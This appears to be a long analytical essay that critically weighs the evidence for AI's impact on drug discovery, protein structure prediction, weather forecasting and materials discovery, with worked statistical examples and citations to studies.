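In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 compounds that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to score about 6,000 compounds developed for other purposes. The network picked out an abandoned diabetes drug, which the team renamed halicin. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. Five years later, Niazi still listed it as preclinical. Part of the reason may be that new antibiotics earn little money.

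The clearest benefit of AI to patients so far came from an existing drug. In February 2020 BenevolentAI's researchers searched the company's database of biomedical findings and proposed that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID-19. Large randomized trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. This is weak evidence of AI's ability to design drugs, because Eli Lilly already had the pill and it was known to be safe enough to sell.

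### Success rates in Phase I and Phase II

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined the pipelines of companies founded around AI. According to the summary *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, 75 of these companies' molecules had entered trials since 2015. By December 2023, 24 had completed Phase I and 21 of those had succeeded (87.5%), compared with a historical average between 40 and 65%. Ten had completed Phase II and four of those had succeeded, in line with the usual 30 to 40%.

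With so few molecules, chance could have moved both figures a long way. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. If *n* is the number of molecules, *p* is the observed success rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For Phase II, *p* is 0.4 and *n* is 10, so this becomes

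(0.400 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × 0.183) / 1.384 = 0.428 ± 0.260

The true Phase II success rate could therefore be from about 17% to 69%. AI-designed drugs might succeed at this stage twice as often as other drugs, or half as often. The same formula gives a range of 69% to 96% for Phase I. Even the low end of that range is above the historical average, so the Phase I result is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

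There are other explanations, however. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that much of the data comes from their own announcements. Many Phase I failures are also business decisions. A large company with a full pipeline can drop a safe but unexciting drug, while a startup with two drugs and impatient investors may keep developing one like it.

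Jayatunga and colleagues argue that AI is good at finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a different explanation from a 2026 paper by Andreas Bender and colleagues: most AI programs work on familiar targets, where unexpected problems in Phase I are less likely whether or not AI is used. Both explanations may be true. A fair test would compare AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for equally familiar targets.

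### What a better Phase I is worth

Suppose the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes. The trade group BIO calculated that, from 2011 to 2020, 52% of drugs passed Phase I, 28.9% of those passed Phase II and 57.8% of those passed Phase III. Regulators then approved 90.6% of the applications. A drug entering trials thus had an overall chance of

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079

or 7.9%. With the Phase I rate of the AI group, it becomes

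0.875 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.132

or 13.2%, which is 1.7 times as high. Jayatunga and colleagues made a similar calculation and got roughly a doubling. The gain depends heavily on the starting point. With the FDA's rough figure of 70% for Phase I, it shrinks to 1.25 times.

The calculation also assumes that the extra drugs that survive Phase I are as likely to work as the rest, which may not be true. Out of 100 ordinary drugs, 52 pass Phase I and 15 of those pass Phase II. If AI gets about 35 more through Phase I by making them safer, but none of the extra drugs works, then 15 out of 87 or 88 pass Phase II, and the Phase II rate falls to 17%. The overall chance of success does not rise, and the company has paid for 35 more Phase II trials. A rate of 17% is just inside the Wilson interval, so four successes in ten cannot rule out even this extreme case.

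IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count, presented at the 2026 annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered trials, 60 of which had completed Phase I. These numbers cannot simply be added to the earlier ones, because a treatment can complete a phase without succeeding in it.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the best test so far of the full promise, because AI helped both choose the target and design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico's software analyzed data from patients' tissue and proposed the enzyme TNIK as a target. The company then used generative models to design compounds that block it. The work up to that point took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the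 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo.

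This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The published 95% intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference of 119 mL between the groups, with a range from about −11 to 248 mL. That range includes zero, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect.

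Two other drugs for the same disease, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, did well in Phase II and then failed in Phase III, which is another reason for caution. Rentosertib's Phase III trial should show clearly whether it works, but not until late 2029. By then the drug will have spent about eight years in human trials, compared with the roughly three years that AI may have saved at the start.

### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-discovered"

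Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now before the FDA, has much stronger results. It blocks an enzyme called TYK2, and Takeda bought it from the American company Nimbus in 2023 for $4 billion up front. In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's pill with the same target, on every main and secondary goal of a direct comparison (Gardner 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, pharmaphorum reports. Nearly 3,000 patients took part in Takeda's Phase III program.

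People disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug because of how it was discovered. AI did not discover its target, since Sotyktu, which acts on the same one, has been on the market since 2022. Nimbus and its partner Schrödinger used machine learning alongside physics-based simulations, which chemists have used in some form for decades. Niazi traces programs that fit molecules into proteins to the 1980s. A definition of "AI drug" that covered all such software would also include many older drugs, so zasocitinib would not be the first.

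In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), a drug developer also wonders whether AI is a real departure from the computational methods the industry already had or just a more attractive name for them. The FDA's approval records won't settle the question, because they don't classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them.

In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) distinguish what experiments and older kinds of computation achieved from what machine learning demonstrably added and what generative AI might do in the future. They find that experiments and older computation were decisive for all four of the difficult cancer targets they study in detail, including the protein KRAS. They also find no case yet in which a small molecule designed by generative AI against a truly new target of this kind reached the clinic.

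A treatment can also use AI without having been discovered with it. Moderna and Merck are developing a personalized cancer therapy in which an algorithm selects the targets in each patient's tumor. Doctors give the therapy with an existing drug, and it met its main goals in a Phase III trial in 2026. Primack and Rychlewski classify this use of AI as a decision about individual patients rather than drug discovery. That seems right, although patients may well gain more from this therapy than from most of the drugs in the table.

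### Why better molecules have not yet meant better medicines

In the 2026 perspective article *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited." One of them, the physician David Shaywitz, explains their argument in a column in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz 2026).

They modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages, and found that a better success rate in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, was the most valuable. By BIO's figures, 52% of drugs already pass Phase I, so even a perfect Phase I would multiply the overall chance of approval by only 1.9. A perfect Phase II would multiply it by 3.5. Yet much of the work on AI concerns the search for molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for it.

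A drug has to do more than bind to its target. Public databases list more than a million compounds with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. A company can therefore get much better at finding compounds without getting any better at making medicines. Bender and colleagues also object to the usual practice of comparing AI models by their average scores. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in use, because one is good at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting the bad ones. Bender and colleagues would rather ask whether a model improved a decision in a real project.

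Koller, who builds these systems, argues that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, accurate and cheap. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, and a chemist can measure within days how tightly a molecule binds. Finding out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease takes years and many millions of dollars, and more computing power can't make the disease progress faster. So AI has advanced most in designing molecules for a known target and much less in working out which targets matter, which Koller compares to making better keys, often for "wrong locks" (insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*).

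The evidence on why drugs fail mostly supports Koller. Of 640 new drugs that entered late trials between 1998 and 2008, 54% failed. Lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of those failures and safety for 17%. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, a larger gain than even the favorable Phase I calculation above gives. However, a drug can also lack efficacy because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or because the trial was badly designed. Better molecules would help in the first case, but nobody knows how common it is. Koller's company also sells the kind of biological research she says is missing.

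Scannell studies how well results from a laboratory test or an animal model predict results in patients. He calculates that raising the correlation between the two by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. He says AI trained on poor models of disease just "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He is more hopeful about companies that start from good human data and use AI to get more out of it. But a better disease model also helps competitors, so no single company has much reason to pay for one.

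### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of AI drug discovery reply, with good reason, that trials take years and that most of the candidates are recent. The number of AI-discovered molecules in the 2024 analysis had grown by more than 60% a year. At that rate, about three quarters of them would have entered trials within the previous three years. Of the 75 molecules, 67 were still in trials in 2023. On average, a drug takes 81 months from its first human trial to an application for approval, and the review takes another 16. At that pace, a drug that entered Phase I with DSP-1181 in January 2020 would reach the market in early 2028. The lack of approvals by late 2026 is about what one would expect even if AI-designed drugs were much better than others.

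Bender and colleagues answer that many proponents of AI had promised to shorten exactly these timelines. Early discovery seems to have become faster, at least in the cases that companies publicize, but the later stages are harder to shorten. Koller's team divides the nine years from the choice of a molecule to its launch into 54 months of treating and observing patients, 26 months of organizing trials, 16 months of regulatory review and 12 months of preclinical work. They assume that AI could cut the time spent organizing trials by 40 to 60% and the time spent on preclinical work by 10 to 25%, without shortening the other stages. This would save 12 to 19 months, or 11 to 17% of the total.

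Koller's team acknowledges that these percentages are guesses, but they allow a rough estimate for the whole process. Suppose early discovery takes 18 months instead of 54, as Insilico reports for rentosertib, and the later stages shrink by as much as Koller's team assumes. The total then falls from 162 months to between 107 and 114, making the process about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That would be a large gain for patients and companies, but far smaller than going from "years to months." Hassabis offered that phrase as a possibility for the design of a drug, and people easily mistake it for a promise about finished medicines.

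The argument that it is too early to judge is also weaker for Phase II, where ten results were in by the end of 2023 and looked ordinary. More will arrive each year, and they will be better evidence about AI than the first approval, because approvals are too rare to be a sensitive measure. If the 75 molecules succeed at the industry's usual rate, about 6 will eventually reach the market. If the whole Phase I advantage lasts through the later phases, about 10 will. Chance alone could easily shift either number by two or three.

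## AlphaFold and AI weather forecasting

The promises that AI could predict the shape of a protein and next week's weather have the strongest record of adoption of any since 2015. Researchers could test both far faster than they can test a drug, which takes about a decade to succeed or fail, because both fields were already scoring predictions against measurements.

### The protein folding problem and the CASP test

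A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes experiments. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), determining one structure takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. In five decades, researchers had determined about 130,000 unique structures, which covered less than 0.1% of known proteins.

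The protein folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence alone. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the blind contest that McGreivy would like other fields to copy. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts in roughly the right place, averaged over four definitions of "roughly." If *P*₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of the measured position, and *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, then

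score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction that placed 60% of a protein's amino acids within 1 ångström of their true positions, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 85, the average of those four percentages. The contest's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

Through 2016, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in November 2020. When the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he expected a median of about 80. The actual median was 92.4, and he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had never expected to see such a rapid advance.

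AlphaFold2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. By comparing related sequences from many organisms, AlphaFold2 can infer which parts of the chain lie close together. It therefore works nearly as well for proteins that don't resemble any with a known structure. It also estimates its confidence in the position of each amino acid, and these estimates closely track its actual accuracy.

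### What people promised in 2020 to 2022

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in November 2020 that "in some sense" the problem was solved. Andrei Lupas, who helped assess the results, predicted that AlphaFold2 would change medicine, research and bioengineering, and added, "It will change everything." In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Demis Hassabis said then that it could "open up completely new avenues of scientific discovery" (quoted in Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

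Moult's statement has held up for the task that CASP measured. DeepMind seems to regard the work as finished. It has dissolved the AlphaFold team, though the database stays online, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (August 2026). Moult told the magazine that the breakup did not surprise him, but that related problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet." Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them.

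Lupas's prediction is harder to assess because it had no date and no measure of success. Several groups of economists and data scientists have since tried to measure AlphaFold's effect.

### Counting AlphaFold's users

Graduate students in biology now learn AlphaFold as a standard tool, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite it and more than 200,000 that "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology." *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, an evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), gives a similar estimate of 218,000 for the larger number, but found only about 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold2 directly. Most of the 218,000 must therefore be linked to AlphaFold2 only through other papers, and may have been written without anyone opening the AlphaFold database.

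AlphaFold2 use is still heavy by a stricter count. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the new experimental structures deposited in 2024 belonged to papers that cite AlphaFold2.

### What Hill and Stein measured

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein first asked whether AlphaFold2 had replaced experiments. They used the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish it. After removing duplicates and COVID-19 proteins, they had 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits did not fall after the AlphaFold database came out in July 2021, and papers about new structures appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* as often as before. Near the end of the period, over 60% of deposits used data collected after the AlphaFold database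 came out, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

One possible reason is that structural biologists keep doing what they were trained to do, whether or not it is still worth the money. But predictions also have limits. In a comparison of about 100 structures that Hill and Stein cite, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. Experiments can also show a protein in a particular situation, such as when it is bound to a drug. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay by a group of academics called the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, quotes a survey of structural biologists from a later draft of the study. Only 6% said they always or mostly trust predictions enough to skip the experiment, and 29% said they never do.

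Researchers use AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments. Crystallographers usually interpret their X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. This was difficult for proteins with no similar known structure. Among structures with no detectable similarity to any earlier one, use of the technique rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold2, from just under 50%. By the end of the period, crystallographers were starting from an AlphaFold prediction for over half the structures without a close relative, compared with 10% of the others.

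Hill and Stein also asked whether AlphaFold2 changed research that uses structures. They took 546,646 proteins from a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. They left out papers that report structures. About 8% of the proteins already had an experimental structure in 2021, and these served as the comparison group because the prediction added little for them. The other 92% got a structure for the first time.

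In the study, research on solved and unsolved proteins had been growing at similar rates before 2021. Afterward, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the gap was 35 to 40%. Papers on the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the change.

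This finding is about the direction of research, not its volume. Let *U* be the number of papers on unsolved proteins and *S* the number on solved ones, each before (0) and after (1) the release. The relative rise is

(U₁/U₀) / (S₁/S₀) − 1

If solved and unsolved proteins each had 1,000 papers a year, and biologists then moved 100 of those papers from solved to unsolved proteins, unsolved proteins would have 22% more papers than solved ones (1,100/900 − 1), even though the total had not changed. Hill and Stein's estimates are as consistent with this kind of shift as with a real increase in output.

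A change of direction can still be valuable, as it was for Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which had spent years trying to learn how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a little-known protein called Tmem81, which led the team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that the egg protein recognizes. Experiments confirmed this, and the team published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

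### Why drug research has not followed

Hill and Stein also looked at early drug research, using a public database of more than 24 million measurements of how small molecules act on proteins. They found no significant shift toward the previously unsolved proteins. However, the estimate is imprecise and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so the study could have missed a moderate shift inside companies.

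If the result is right, a lack of suitable proteins probably doesn't explain it. A US National Institutes of Health program estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those. Hill and Stein think it more likely that biologists know too little about the newly visible proteins. Before a company tests molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the unsolved proteins to disease have increased, so drug research may follow. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill said that drug discovery has too many bottlenecks for automating any single task to speed it up much. This is Amdahl's law again, and it agrees with Koller's view that drug research lacks knowledge of targets.

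### Why other studies got different results

Besides the Innovation Growth Lab, three groups studied the same tool with different comparisons. Google DeepMind supported the lab's evaluation, though the lab says it kept full control of the method and the report. Mengyi Sun and colleagues name no funder and declare no competing interests, but they thank participants in a seminar at Google DeepMind. Hill and Stein also name no funder, and they thank a Google DeepMind economist for comments. A Canadian public research council funded Myra Mohnen and Joshua Gans.

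| Study | What it compares | Main result for experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | The whole field before and after July 2021 | Number of deposits almost unchanged |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold2 and those who do not | Users submit 45 to 49% more structures |
| Sun and colleagues | The field's actual course and its earlier trend | A long decline in the share of novel proteins stopped |
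| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and those it predicts badly | 41% more deposits for well-predicted proteins, but no more first structures |

Users submit nearly 50% more structures while the total hardly moves, partly because they account for a small share of deposits. If that share is about 20%, and users would otherwise have submitted a third fewer, AlphaFold2 raised the total by only about 7%, which is easy to miss in a noisy series. Selection may explain the rest. The evaluation adjusts for lasting differences between researchers, but a laboratory that wins a large grant might take up AlphaFold2 and solve more structures in the same year. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. They also found much smaller gains in overall output, with individual researchers publishing 2.5% more papers and laboratories about 5% more.

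Mohnen and Gans's 41% is also compatible with a flat total, because laboratories may have switched from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Their disagreement with Sun and colleagues is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share about 70% of their sequence, and count a protein as novel if earlier researchers had not studied any protein in its group. The share of novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until 2021, then leveled off. Mohnen and Gans measure how different each protein is from the nearest solved one, and find that this difference shrank in new work. A protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one would be novel by Sun and colleagues' definition, even though Mohnen and Gans would measure it as fairly close.

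Definitions can't explain everything, since Mohnen and Gans also found fewer structures with entirely new folds. Each method has a weakness. Sun and colleagues have to assume that the old decline would have continued, even though the pandemic had just disrupted laboratories. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by comparing proteins within the same years, but AlphaFold2 predicts some kinds of protein better than others, and interest in those kinds may have been rising anyway. It is therefore unsettled whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to explore new areas. The shift in other basic research is better established, because Sun and colleagues also found it using different data.

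### Claims for AI weather models

Weather services combine observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, then use the laws of physics to calculate on a supercomputer how it will change. Forecasts made this way have improved by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago.

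AI models learn from past weather instead. Most of them train on ERA5, a public record of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 by running old observations through a physics model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast trained on data from 1979 to 2017. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

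The early claims were about speed. Nvidia said in 2022 that its model FourCastNet was about 45,000 times as fast as a conventional forecast, and in 2023 Huawei claimed a factor of 10,000 for Pangu-Weather. These figures leave out the work of training the models and estimating the current weather. The AI models take that estimate from the physics-based system. In November 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind claimed in *Science* that GraphCast had been more accurate than ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and that it produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialized chip.

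The AI weather models were compared with ECMWF's forecast, which was widely regarded as the best in the world. McGreivy's objection to AI for fluid equations, that researchers compare it with weak alternatives, therefore does not apply here. ECMWF also ran several of the AI models on its own current data and published their forecasts daily beside its own.

### How forecasts are scored

Every forecast meets its test within days. Weather services commonly use the root mean square error, which for *N* places is

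error = √(Σ (forecast − observed)² / N)

They also calculate how well the forecast's departures from normal match the real ones. They subtract the normal value so that a forecast gets no credit for predicting that July will be warmer than January. A perfect match scores 1, and forecasters usually consider a large-scale forecast useful down to about 0.6. National centers exchange these scores under World Meteorological Organization rules, so developers can compare a new model with existing ones.

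Scoring forecasts by squared error, however, favors blurry ones. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 meters per second to one of two towns and leave the other calm, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks a town will be right half the time, with a mean squared error of 0 when right and 400 when wrong, or 200 on average. A forecaster who predicts 10 meters per second for both towns always gets 100, which is a better score, although neither town will have that weather. An AI model trained to reduce squared error learns to hedge in the same way, so its forecasts get blurrier the further ahead it predicts. Part of the early models' lead on this score came from blurring.

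Newer models avoid much of this by producing many different sharp forecasts, as weather services have long done with physics models. DeepMind's GenCast, published in *Nature* in December 2024, beat ECMWF's set of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 targets, as measured by scores that reward realistic probabilities.

### Operational use since 2025

ECMWF began running its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally on February 25, 2025. A version that produces many forecasts followed on July 1. The center reported that AIFS used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as its physics model and beat it by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The typical gain is smaller. ECMWF kept running the physics model alongside AIFS.

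The US weather agency NOAA put a model based on GraphCast into operation in December 2025. It needs 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's conventional model and predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better at long range, but NOAA said it was worse at predicting their strength. In India, the government sent forecasts of the 2025 monsoon's arrival, made partly with AI models, to about 38 million farmers. Forecasts like these reach the public directly, so weather is one of the few fields where AI has already produced results that people use outside research. It is much less certain how much harm or loss the better forecasts prevent.

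The most serious known weakness of AI weather models is in forecasting extremes. In a 2025 study, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared leading AI models with ECMWF's physics model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics model did better, and the AI models tended to predict values too close to earlier records. In another 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, which then forecast the strongest storms as weaker ones. It did better when the training data included strong storms from a different ocean. Average scores barely reflect this weakness because record-breaking weather is rare, though that is when people most need warnings.

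AI models also still depend on physics models, which produced ERA5 and produce the estimates of current weather from which most AI forecasts start. Researchers have built systems that work from raw observations, such as Aardvark Weather in 2025, but the main weather services have not switched to them. For now, AI has replaced only the calculation that turns an estimate of current weather into a forecast.

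### What the two cases had in common

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting had both spent decades collecting data in a standard form and sharing it for free. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 unique protein structures would have cost about $13 billion, and no AI company paid for them. Specialists in both fields had also agreed on how to score predictions before AI companies got involved, and they tested predictions against results that did not yet exist or were still secret when the predictions were made. Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein folding partly because it could find out clearly whether it had succeeded.

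AlphaFold and AI weather models also had users whose existing systems could take their output. Crystallographers had software that started from a similar structure, and they could put a predicted structure straight into it. Weather services could send out AI forecasts through the same channels as their old ones. The Innovation Growth Lab describes AlphaFold2 as suited to one type of problem, which is a bottleneck for its field and has a large space of possible answers and enough data to train on. Weather forecasting fits that description fairly well.

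A weather forecast is closer to what people ultimately want than a protein structure is. A farmer can act on a forecast the same day, whereas a protein structure is one of many things a biologist needs before a patient gets a new drug. AI weather models therefore reached the public within about two years of their first strong results. Six years after AlphaFold2's first strong results, it has mainly changed how biologists work and what they study.

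## New materials: GNoME and the A-Lab

On November 29, 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new inorganic crystals, solids of the kind used in batteries, computer chips and solar panels. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called the discovery "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" and said about 380,000 of the crystals were stable enough for laboratories to try making. On the same day, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

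GNoME's developers judged its predictions mainly by whether a slower calculation matched them, because most of the predicted crystals had no measurements to compare with. By contrast, researchers can check a weather forecast within days and a predicted protein structure in the next CASP contest.

### What "stable" means in a calculation

In these calculations, a crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other crystals. Researchers estimate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to quantum mechanics.

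Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB whose energy is 1.0 electronvolt (eV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate A₃B could split into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB. The average energy of those products is

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−1.0)) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom

On a graph of energy against composition, lines joining the stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull. A new compound counts as stable if it falls below the existing hull. In this example, A₃B is stable if density functional theory (DFT) puts it at −0.6 eV, which is below the hull, but would tend to split at −0.4 eV, which is above it.

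Whether a material counts as stable therefore depends on which competitors people have calculated. GNoME's 2.2 million crystals lie below the hull of earlier materials, but many compete with one another. Once the team had added them all, 381,000 remained on the new hull. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) note that GNoME displaced at least 5,000 materials that earlier databases had listed as stable, and that later discoveries could displace GNoME's.

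The figure of 800 years seems to be based on all 2.2 million GNoME materials. Computational methods had added 28,000 stable materials in about a decade, and at 2,800 a year it would take 786 years to find 2.2 million. But those 28,000 were all on the convex hull. GNoME found 381,000 materials on the hull, which would take 136 years at the same rate.

### How GNoME proposes crystals

GNoME is a neural network that treats a crystal as a web of neighboring atoms and predicts its energy. The team generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. Some swaps replaced only some of an element's atoms, and 61% of the 381,000 stable crystals came from these partial swaps. A second method started from a chemical formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

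GNoME picked promising candidates, and the team calculated their energies with DFT and used the results to train the next version. Over six rounds, the share of GNoME's picks that DFT calculations confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a known arrangement of atoms, and from under 3% to 33% for those that began as formulas. This is a strong technical result, although DFT is approximate. When the team used a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable.

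GNoME used databases frozen in 2021, and other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals it found. These matches show that GNoME can find crystals that people can make, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts to make the others would have failed.

### Cheetham and Seshadri's test

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri asked whether GNoME's proposals were novel, credible and useful. They examined the first 250 entries in a public selection of 2,047, then 10 random entries from the full list of 384,870.

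Some entries were hard to believe. TbSmF₃₀, for example, contains fluorine molecules, which no fluoride is known to contain. Many others put nearly identical metals, such as terbium and samarium, in separate positions, although such metals almost always mix at random in real crystals.

Other entries were credible but not very new. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is almost the same as a phosphate that chemists described in 1976, with arsenic in place of phosphorus. All ten random entries had a recognizable relative in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that people have made or found.

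About 11% of the compounds on the full list contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which limits their usefulness. Merchant and Cubuk had highlighted 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the examples in the paper contain elements that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. Nobody had demonstrated a function for any of the 384,870 entries, so Cheetham and Seshadri would call them proposed compounds rather than materials.

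Ten random entries are a small sample. Even if 26% of the list had no known relative, there would be about a 5% chance that none of those entries appeared in the sample. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some truly novel compounds, and they thought the approach was sound because most of the overall compositions were credible. Their criticism applies most strongly to DeepMind's claim to have expanded the stable materials "known to humanity" by an order of magnitude.

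### How the A-Lab works

The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials that predates GNoME, and the team used DeepMind's data to double-check the targets' stability. People often say, incorrectly, that the A-Lab made GNoME's crystals.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab works. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and the temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. Software then estimates what the powder contains. If less than half of it is the target material, another program uses the earlier results and calculated reaction energies to choose a new recipe. The laboratory ran 353 experiments this way with little human help.

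Of the 17 targets that the current version of the paper lists as failures, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow. The team later made two of those 11 by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. For three other targets, the DFT energies were probably wrong. All the targets were calculated to be stable or nearly stable, and within that narrow range, greater calculated stability did not clearly make success more likely.

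### Identifying a powder with X-rays

The dispute over the A-Lab is mostly about how its software identified the products. In powder X-ray diffraction, researchers shine X-rays on a powder and record how strongly it scatters them at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak where

λ = 2 × d × sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, and the peak appears at an angle of 2θ from the incoming beam. The peaks' positions give the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which elements the layers contain, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

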